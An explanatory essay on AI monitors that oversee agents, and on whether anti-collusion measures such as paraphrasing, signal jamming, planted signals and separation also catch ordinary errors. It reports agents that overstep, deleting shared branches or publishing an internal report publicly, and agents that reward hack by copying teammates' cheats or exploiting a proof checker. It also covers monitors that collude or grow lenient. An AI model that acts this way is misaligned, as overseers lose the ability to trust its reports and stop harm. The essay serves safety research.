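# Anti-collusion measures for untrusted AI monitors and what they do against non-strategic failure

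## How one AI model monitors another, and what the four measures are

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads the work of another model, called the actor, and flags whatever looks wrong or harmful. Developers use monitors mainly to oversee agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and browsing the web, and produce more work than people can read. An untrusted monitor is one capable enough that its developers cannot rule out hidden aims. It is often a copy of the actor. Such a monitor might collude with the actor, which means knowingly passing bad work because the two are coordinating. Researchers have proposed four measures to prevent or expose collusion: paraphrasing the actor's output, jamming possible signals, planting fake signals, and separating the monitor from the actor. However, much of the bad work that monitors have to catch involves no coordination.

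### A coding agent and its monitor

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a second model reads it along with the engineer's request and decides whether to allow it. The second model blocks the command because the engineer may have meant only the branches on her own machine, and the deletion would be hard to undo. The coding agent is called the actor, and the second model is called the monitor.

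The example follows one in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes how the company added such a monitor to its coding agent, Claude Code. Previously, the agent asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, the monitor reviews all actions except those that cannot change anything and edits inside the project folder. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor did far better than paid human testers at stopping planted dangerous commands.

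OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent approves or denies any action that would reach outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, justify the split by the agents' different jobs. Training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat an approval step as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Their argument does not depend on either agent scheming, and they warn against relying on the reviewer as protection from a model that strategically hides its intent.

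Some monitors review an agent's work only after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how companies have monitors review records of what their internal agents did and pass suspicious cases to human staff. OpenAI reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic this way, roughly 30 minutes after the event, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). A flag raised after the event can still lead to a repair, but it comes too late to prevent an agent from, for example, deleting a branch.

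What goes wrong in these settings is varied. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- it is overeager, and goes further than the user would approve in trying to help;
- it makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a private test copy;
- someone has planted hostile instructions in a file or web page that it reads;
- it is misaligned, and pursues a goal of its own.

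When the company wrote this, it had not seen misaligned action of that kind in practice, and it tuned the monitor to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. Both are non-strategic failures, meaning harmful acts or missed errors that no model intended as part of a plan to escape detection. The branch deletion is one example. In another, at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent published the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives monitoring a similarly broad purpose, which is to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unsanctioned strategies.

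### Why use a monitor that nobody trusts

A developer could avoid collusion by choosing a monitor too weak to be dangerous, but a weak monitor may miss subtle faults. Any model can recognise a deletion command, but it is harder to judge whether "clean up old branches" covers branches that colleagues are still using. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Trębacz and colleagues found in their tests of Auto-review that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted.

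A strong monitor can follow a strong actor's work, but its developers know less about what its goals might be. The idea of using such a monitor anyway comes from research on overseeing models that may be deceptive. According to the Alignment Forum's *untrusted monitoring* entry, collusion is the central way this approach can fail. Evidence of a monitor's ability is not evidence of its trustworthiness, or vice versa. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) therefore want outside evaluators to test two separate claims: that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors are trusted.

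The question is practical because developers already use the same or closely related models as both monitors and actors. It is now typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer as "the same underlying model" with different tasks. OpenAI's researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks. They can't measure this cleanly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in the model's code and in code written by people. A difference between these rates could have innocent causes, since the two kinds of code differ in other ways.

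Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily for its own programming. The older, less capable Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed proposed code changes for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects. Claude models also graded and monitored Mythos Preview during training and testing. Anthropic acknowledged that this created the potential for collusion, but judged collusion unlikely. Researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, including some random samples, and had found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. Anthropic also staged a small number of scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might be tempted to overlook another instance's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. This second result is weak evidence, because the scenarios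 were probably not very realistic and the company relied largely on another Claude model to grade them.

### Recall, false alarms and thresholds

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of truly bad actions that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Suppose that a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and that its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%:

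| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 278 flags, or about 29%, are right. Acceptable actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces 198 false alarms. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were bad, the same monitor would catch 8 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so about 4% of its flags would be right. The share of correct flags therefore depends on how often the actor misbehaves as well as on the monitor.

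Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag those that reach a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. Anthropic's monitor makes the same trade-off in two steps. A quick filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of the actions in a sample of real company traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions. A slower check then reviewed the actions the filter had flagged. With both steps, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. In the example of 10,000 actions, the filter alone would catch about 93 of the 100 bad actions and stop about 840 acceptable ones, while the two steps together would catch 83 and stop about 40. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test on. The true miss rate for the two steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

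Where to set the threshold depends on what a flag costs. In their work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a flag as

P(right) × saving − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

where P(right) is the chance that the flag is correct and P(wrong) the chance that it is not. To take invented figures, let a person need ten minutes to check a flag, and let a false alarm waste another five. If 29% of flags are right, a correct flag has to save about 47 minutes of trouble before flagging pays for itself. Preventing the loss of a shared branch probably does; pointing out a misspelt comment does not. OpenAI chose to accept somewhat lower recall in its code reviewer for the sake of fewer false alarms, on the grounds that engineers stop using a noisy tool.

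Recall is also the harder of the two rates to measure, since nobody has a full list of the bad actions in real traffic. Developers therefore test monitors on planted cases, but GovAI points out that the results mean little unless those cases resemble real ones. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged on their own. GovAI objects that if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour, this result shows little about how well the monitor catches subtler misbehaviour.

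Researchers often compare monitors by their AUROC, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a random bad action a higher suspicion score than a random good one. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks bad actions above good ones has an AUROC of 1. Suppose a monitor gives two bad actions scores of 9 and 4 and three good actions scores of 6, 3 and 1. The bad action has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a bad and a good action, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

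A monitor can become more lenient without any change in its AUROC. With a threshold of 4, the monitor in this example flags both bad actions. If it starts scoring every action one point lower, the order of the actions and the AUROC stay the same, but the bad action that used to score 4 now scores 3 and is not flagged. Lowering the threshold by one point would fix this, but it would not help if the monitor had become worse at telling bad actions from good ones. A measure against collusion could in principle affect either the monitor's leniency or its ability to tell bad actions from good ones.

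### The four measures

In paraphrasing, another model rewords the actor's output without changing its meaning, and the monitor reads only the reworded version. In the branches example, the monitor would see a command with the same effect and reworded versions of the actor's comments and explanation, so the actor and monitor could not rely on exact wording to collude.

Signal jamming adds randomness to what passes between actor and monitor, so that they cannot rely on any agreed signal. For example, the system might shuffle the order of the files in a proposed change, or vary the layout, without altering what the change does.

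A synthetic collusion signal is a fake sign of coordination that the overseer (the people or software in charge of both models) plants to test the monitor. The overseer could show the monitor the branch deletion twice, once unchanged and once with the fake sign added, and check whether the monitor judges the second version more leniently. Unlike paraphrasing and jamming, this test doesn't change the engineer's real work.

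Separating the monitor from the actor reduces what the two have in common. One way is to give the monitor a fresh context, a new conversation that includes the deletion command but not the exchange that produced it. Another is to use a different model as the monitor instead of a copy of the actor.

Anthropic already uses a form of separation in auto mode, though for a reason other than collusion. Its monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the results its tools return. The company feared that an agent could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision with a plausible excuse, such as that the user had implicitly approved the deletion. When its engineers restored the prose and tool results, the monitor did worse on the overeager actions. But without them, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot determine whether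 the agent looked up the name or made it up. Human reviewers seem to be swayed by explanations too. According to an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI, described by Help Net Security, people reviewing an agent's code tend to go along with the agent's account of it. One of the methods used in that analysis assumes that no one is deliberately exploiting the system.

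So at least one of the four measures can change what a monitor catches even when there is no collusion. This is less obvious for the others. Paraphrasing might remove misleading wording, or it might remove the detail that revealed an error. A planted signal might reveal nothing about a monitor that is merely careless. The question for each measure is how it affects recall and the false alarm rate when no models are colluding.

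## Deliberate collusion and the failures that resemble it

Suppose the monitor in the branches example allows the deletion, and the engineer's colleagues lose their work. The logs show a bad action and a wrong verdict, but several things could explain the verdict. The monitor may have thought the engineer wanted the shared branches deleted. It may have noticed the mistake but allowed it because nothing in its training favoured flagging it, or because it tends to be lenient towards other models' work. It colluded only if it allowed the deletion because it and the actor were both working towards something the engineer did not want.

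### Three conditions for collusion

A monitor colludes with an actor if three things are true:

1. The monitor recognises that the work is bad.
2. It passes the work anyway.
3. It does so because it expects the actor to share or serve its own aim.

These conditions can be defined by a monitor's behaviour, whatever goes on inside the model. A monitor recognises a fault if it names the fault when asked about it directly. It expects the actor to serve the monitor's aim if its verdicts become more favourable when it learns that the actor is pursuing that aim.

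A monitor makes an honest miss when it passes bad work because it does not recognise the work as bad. This can happen even after the monitor recognises a danger, as it did when Anthropic's monitor wrongly concluded that users had consented.

A monitor can also pass work that it recognises as bad without expecting anything in return from the actor. It may be indifferent, meaning that it notices the fault but nothing in its instructions or training encourages it to raise a flag. Or it may be lenient towards certain authors, or towards everyone, without following any plan.

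| | Recognises the fault? | Passes the work? | Why it passes the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working monitor | Yes | No | – |
| Honest miss | No | Yes | The work looks acceptable |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Nothing favours flagging it |
| Leniency without a plan | Yes, or partly | Yes | It goes easy on the author, or on everyone |
| Collusion | Yes | Yes | It expects the actor to share or serve its aim |

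These categories can overlap. One likely source of leniency is self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to judge an action more kindly when the conversation presents that action as the model's own. If the bias makes the model perceive a fault as less serious, the failure is partly leniency and partly an honest miss.

Economists have studied the same problem among people. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker, and distinguishes what the supervisor observes from what the supervisor reports. In one example, an inspector samples a worker's pieces and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the inspector earns a fixed wage and has no private dealings with the worker, the inspector gains nothing by lying, and the owner can rely on the report. But if the worker can reward the inspector in ways the owner cannot see, both can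 gain by understating the faults. In the extreme case, where the owner observes only that the pieces arrived, the inspector's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire one.

These hidden rewards are often non-monetary. Workers can spare a foreman strikes and complaints, and Tirole also counts mutual affection and respect. His theory of collusion therefore includes some of what the table calls leniency. It leaves out indifference, because the model takes the supervisor's effort as given. A fixed wage removes the inspector's reason to lie but provides no reason to look carefully. The analogy with AI is weakest on how collusion starts. Tirole's coalitions depend largely on long relationships in which each side can return favours, whereas two copies of a model might share an aim without ever having dealt with each other.

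The condition that the monitor recognises the fault should also cover a monitor that avoids looking because it expects to find bad work. *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) includes a case in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. That supervisor never sees the particular fault, but few people would call the failure an honest miss.

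Many writers on AI use "collusion" more broadly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the term whenever AI agents cooperate "in an undesired manner". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, defines it as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because it interacted with other agents. By that definition, a monitor that believes an actor's plausible excuse has colluded. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires secret collaboration, but the collaboration can be tacit, arising "through observation and imitation", and needs no explicit malicious intent.

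Broad definitions of collusion help catalogue how groups of agents can go wrong, but they are less useful for finding out whether a measure against collusion also catches ordinary errors. If every error that passes between two models counts as collusion, then stopping any such error prevents collusion by definition, and there is no separate question about ordinary errors left to test.

### Hiding the author from the monitor

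The narrower definition suggests testing whether the verdict would change if the monitor could not tell who wrote the work or what the author wanted. In the branches example, the overseer could show the monitor the same request and deletion command several times, varying only the information about the author. One version might attribute the command to a copy of the monitor, another might attribute it to a person, and a third might name no author.

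If the verdict stays the same when the monitor learns who wrote the command, the likely explanations are an honest miss and indifference. The overseer can tell these apart by asking the monitor whether the command exceeds what the engineer requested. If the monitor says yes, it could recognise the fault and passed the command for some other reason. If the verdict becomes more favourable, either leniency or collusion could explain it.

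Telling a monitor what the actor was trying to do can help distinguish deliberate collusion from failures that resemble it, depending on how the monitor's judgement changes. A monitor may reasonably become more lenient if it learns that the actor was trying to free up disk space, since that makes an innocent explanation more likely. It should become stricter if it learns that the actor wanted to destroy a colleague's work. A monitor that becomes more lenient after learning of an aim the user would reject is behaving as a colluding monitor would.

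Academic journals use a version of this remedy when they keep referees anonymous. Tirole points out that anonymity makes the referee's dealings with the author a single encounter, which leaves little room for exchanging favours. It probably also makes criticising an acquaintance less awkward. So anonymity can improve a referee's reports without showing whether the referee had been trading favours or just being kind.

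The test can also miss collusion. If a monitor works out the author from the work itself, or assumes that the author is a copy of itself unless told otherwise, removing the name would change nothing. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text that it wrote or that resembles what it would write, could also persist without the name, because the text is unchanged. The test therefore gives clearer evidence when the verdict changes than when it stays the same.

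Reading what the models wrote is not enough to detect collusion. In one set of tests used in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), only 2 of 229 collusive episodes mentioned the coordination in the transcript. Innocent teamwork can also look suspicious. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, has a model rate their conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, where 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

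A monitor may also give different verdicts on the same case by chance. Suppose it flags the deletion in 8 of 10 runs with the author hidden and in 6 of 10 with the author named. Chance alone would often produce a gap like that, but it would be an unlikely explanation if the figures were 80 and 60 out of 100. The overseer therefore has to run each version many times, which also shows how consistent the monitor's verdicts are.

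### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this kind of repetition to ask how AI models fail. A model might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome, or by being a "hot mess" whose errors follow no pattern. They divided a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. The researchers then calculated error-incoherence, their term for variance divided by total error, with both summed over all the questions. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

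If a flag scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the right answer for a bad action is 1. A monitor that flags the action with probability p has an average squared error of 1 − p, which is the sum of bias², (1 − p)², and variance, p(1 − p). A monitor that flags the action in 80% of runs has an error of 0.2, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. A monitor that never flags the action has an error of 1, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

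This difference determines whether repetition helps. If the overseer runs the first monitor three times and takes the majority verdict, its chance of catching the action rises from 80% to about 90%. The second monitor will miss the action however often it runs. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

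Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU);
- real programming problems (SWE-bench), which the researchers scored by the software tests that each solution passed;
- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

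They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the programming problems, they used squared errors, as in the monitor example. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related formula that compares probability distributions, and other versions gave similar results. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

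On all the tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had less consistent errors, although accuracy was similar. A LessWrong post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper*, suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models. The experiment does not rule out this explanation.

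Making a model larger doesn't reliably make its remaining errors more or less systematic. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, but that trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not follow it. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The large models in the study date from mid-2025, and none of the tasks involved monitoring another model, so the figures are a poor guide to how today's monitors fail.

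"Bias" in this study means consistent error, whether or not it is strategic. In a LessWrong post, RobertM objected that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as highly coherent. One of the researchers agreed in the discussion of *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, and another suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. A deceptive model that reliably brought about an unwanted outcome would also show up as bias, as would a monitor that always takes "clean up old branches" to include shared ones.

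Bias can also come from the training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. For example, if a company rewarded a monitor for rarely interrupting users, the monitor could learn to pass doubtful commands every time, failing consistently without any plan to help the actor. Consistent errors are therefore weak evidence of collusion. Inconsistent verdicts on an unchanged case are somewhat better evidence against it, since a monitor with a settled plan to pass the work would be expected to pass it most of the time.

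### Agents that copied a teammate's cheating

Bad behaviour that spreads from one agent to another can look like collusion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how AI agents pick up reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as an agent, and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Most agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

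Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to make the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

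Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and showed each agent the previous code of six neighbours, without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

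Several of the experiments work like the test of hiding the author, although they concern actors choosing whether to copy a cheat and not monitors choosing whether to pass one. They varied the source of the cheat, what its author said about it and how the system had treated it:

| What changed | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Lone agent sees no cheat, or sees one with no author named | 4 of 60, or 12 of 60 |
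| Accepted cheat appears as the agent's own earlier attempt, or as a teammate's work | 72 of 84, or 84 of 84 |
| Cheater says nothing in the team chat, or endorses the cheat | 54 of 84, or 53 of 84 |
| No warning in the team chat, or a warning from an honest agent | 54 of 84, or 18 of 84 |
| Record shows the cheat as accepted, or adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96%, or 68% |

Lone agents cheated more after seeing a cheat with no author, and naming an accepted teammate as its source made no further difference. Agents in a team copied the cheat somewhat more when it was presented as a teammate's work than when it was presented as their own. But the cheater's endorsement had no effect, which would be surprising if the agents had been joining a common plan. Approval by the system mattered much more. With no teammate's work to see, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence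 saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

Vaid gives two explanations, which may both be right. The agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, and the record also shows them a working method for passing a test that honest code fails. Neither explanation requires the agents to expect anything from one another. Imitation best describes the result. It might count as tacit collusion under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which includes imitation, but that definition also requires secrecy, and these agents copied from an open record.

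In one experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers played a role close to a monitor's, reading each submission and deciding whether to accept it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 workers that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 also cheated. The model's readiness to cheat as a worker did not make it approve cheats as a reviewer. This is evidence that instances of one model don't automatically approve each other's cheating, but only for this model and one kind of fault. Code written around specific tests is probably easy to recognise, and the reviewer might do much worse on subtle errors, especially those that copies of a model share.

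Not every model imitated the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The study covers only programming problems with a single faulty test. It also doesn't show how often such chains begin in real use, because the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Vaid treats the problem as imitation, and therefore proposes that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before that label appears. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the record had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted. Disrupting secret signals between the agents would have done little to reduce this cheating, because the cheat and the label were in plain view.

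### One hundred agents and a flawed proof checker

A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 is a harder case. Vaid cites it as *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues. Kumari reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026) that the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers instructed them to produce genuine proofs and not to cheat.

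The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a weakness in the program that checked the proofs. Over about 27 minutes the exploit spread, and agents used it to obtain credit for the other 34 problems. According to Kumari, the agents divided as follows:

- about 9% exploited the weakness;
- another 5% began honestly and then took it up;
- 24% became whistleblowers;
- 62% remained unaware of it.

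Much of the exploit's spread looks like imitation. Agents found it in the library of accepted proofs, and some that had been working honestly began to treat the automatic checks as the real rules. The agents were also competing, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. An agent that copied the exploit took credit its rivals could have had, which is hard to reconcile with a shared aim.

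Some agents passed the technique on directly in private messages, which is closer to coordination than copying it from a library is. The published counts of behaviour cannot show whether this was part of a joint plan, because that depends on why the agents sent the messages. An agent might share a technique to recruit an ally or because it had been told to share findings.

The proof checker's miss was honest, because it had no way to tell that the proofs were false. The unaware agents did not recognise the false proofs either. The agents that knew of the exploit are all in groups that used it or raised the alarm. The figures include no group that noticed the cheating, took no part in it and kept quiet to protect the cheaters, which would most resemble a colluding monitor.

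No one had instructed the whistleblowers to police the other agents. One investigated after losing a difficult problem, warned other agents, filed bug reports and stopped work until someone restored the system's integrity. Another tested the weakness independently and posted a public warning. Several proposed stricter checks. A different incident in 2026 had no known whistleblowers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the agents exposed to bad behaviour in that incident may already have been inclined towards it, which would make the influence of other agents look stronger than it was.

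In the DeepMind study, detecting the cheating did not stop it. The agents could not remove false proofs, reopen problems or block the cheaters, and nobody was watching the feedback channel in real time. An overseer who saw only the final tally of 71 accepted problems might have suspected that the agents had agreed to keep quiet, even though about a quarter of them had reported the fault.

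## The argument that the measures cannot help against ordinary errors

If a monitor allows the branch deletion because it honestly believes the engineer wanted the shared branches gone, it has no secret arrangement with the actor for an overseer to break up. This suggests a simple argument that measures against collusion cannot help with ordinary errors:

1. Each measure works by disrupting a message, or shared knowledge, between actor and monitor.
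2. In a non-strategic failure, the monitor's miss does not depend on any such message or knowledge.
3. So disrupting it leaves the miss in place.
4. Altering or withholding what the monitor reads can remove evidence of a fault but cannot add any.
5. So the detection of ordinary errors stays the same or gets worse.

Premises 3 and 5 follow from the other three, which need support of their own.

### What the measures disrupt

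The economics paper *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies a measure against collusion that fits the argument well. In its model, a criminal can bribe a monitor to destroy evidence. The employer detects a false report with probability q and then dismisses the monitor, who loses the wage w. In the simplest version, a monitor accepts any bribe larger than the expected loss, qw, so a criminal who knows w can offer slightly more and always succeed. But if the employer draws each monitor's wage at random and keeps it secret from the criminal, a small bribe may fail and a large one may cost more than the crime is worth.

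Suppose a criminal gains 60 from a crime and would lose 100 if punished. To deter the crime with a fixed wage, the employer has to raise the monitor's expected loss to 60. With the best random wages, an average expected loss of about 23 is enough. Ortner and Chassang also find savings of more than half under plausible assumptions.

The secrecy helps only because the monitor can be bribed. Without bribes, the monitor, like Tirole's inspector, has no reason to lie, so randomising wages would gain nothing. However, the model assumes that the monitor always sees the crime, so it includes no honest misses for a measure to reduce.

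Among the measures for AI models, paraphrasing, jamming and separation fit premise 1 easily. Planted signals work less directly. A monitor with information about the fakes cannot reliably tell whether a real signal came from the actor.

### Why changing the text cannot add evidence

Premise 4 rests on a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let X be whether an action is bad, Y everything the actor produced, and Z what the monitor reads after the overseer has reworded, scrambled or cut Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. If Z depends only on Y and on chance, then

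I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing the actor's output cannot add information about whether the action was bad, and it may lose some. The two sides of the inequality are equal when Z keeps all of Y's information about X.

For example, suppose an agent copies customer records to a backup server every night and always reports success, although half of the jobs fail. The log has 5,000 lines, and only one of them differs between good and failed jobs. It gives the number of records written, which is 48,210 after a good job and 0 after a failed one. Anyone who reads that line knows whether the job failed, which is worth one bit. Here is what a perfect reader could do with various versions of the log:

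| What the monitor reads | Information about the failure | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 1 bit | 0% |
| Faithful rewording of the full log | 1 bit | 0% |
| Summary that omits the line in a random quarter of cases | 0.75 bits | 12.5% |
| Summary that reverses the result in a random tenth of cases | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Summary that always omits the line | 0 bits | 50% |

No version improves on the full log. But a summary with fewer bits can still allow fewer errors than one with more bits, as the third and fourth rows show, so the argument needs another step to connect information to error rates.

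Tran and Kiela (2026) supply that step in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. If someone finds a rule for judging backup jobs from a summary, a reader with the full log could write the same kind of summary, apply the same rule, and be right equally often. The best reader of the log therefore does at least as well as the best reader of the summary. The same holds for recall and false alarms, because the reader with the log can reproduce both rates. Tran and Kiela use this result to compare one model working alone with several that exchange messages. When both had the same thinking budget, the single model generally did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts, except when the budget was very small.

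The inequality applies only if whoever changes the text has no other evidence about the case. For example, a paraphrasing model that also counted the records on the backup server could add information missing from the log. The inequality covers a fresh context, which only removes part of what the monitor would have read. It also covers a planted signal, which adds text but no evidence as long as the overseer plants it without regard to whether the work is bad. Premise 4 does not cover using a different model as the monitor, because that changes the monitor rather than the text it reads.

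### Cues that nobody meant as signals

Premise 2 leaves out the errors that an honest monitor can pick up from an honest agent. Suppose the agent sees the 0 in the log and mistakenly writes that it is a known display error, and the monitor accepts this explanation. Neither model is colluding, but the monitor misses the problem because of the agent's message.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect, with 29.9% of wrong answers rejected. Ordinary justifications also reduced the rejection rate for correct answers, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

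To separate leniency from ability, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, adding a justification changes d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became more lenient without clearly becoming worse at the task. The effect varied widely, with open models rejecting about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers and two of the six proprietary models rejecting more.

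Code review has produced similar results. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same code while varying the stated author, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier check. All eight changed some of their verdicts. Recall and the false alarm rate moved by nearly the same amount, and models that switched to "vulnerable" often failed to identify the real fault. But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that an author's affiliation made no difference to how two models scored manuscripts or detected errors in them. The effect of a cue may therefore depend on the model or task.

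A monitor's own earlier statements are another possible cue. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models tend to stick to an earlier answer that they can see if it is their own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Models then changed their minds in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that an earlier yes or no can also shift a model's answer to a different question. A monitor that has already called a plan sensible may therefore be less likely to object to the result, even apart from the self-attribution bias that *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) measures.

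Familiar style may also contribute to self-preference, though it is hard to separate from recognising the author. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own work over other text that was about equally predictable to them. Self-preference depended more clearly on whether a judge recognised the work as its own.

Even if these cues cause honest misses, a given measure may not remove them. A faithful paraphrase may remove a familiar style, which is what paraphrase experiments test, but it preserves the meaning and so keeps the agent's mistaken explanation. A fresh context removes the monitor's earlier statements but keeps the explanation if it is part of the work under review.

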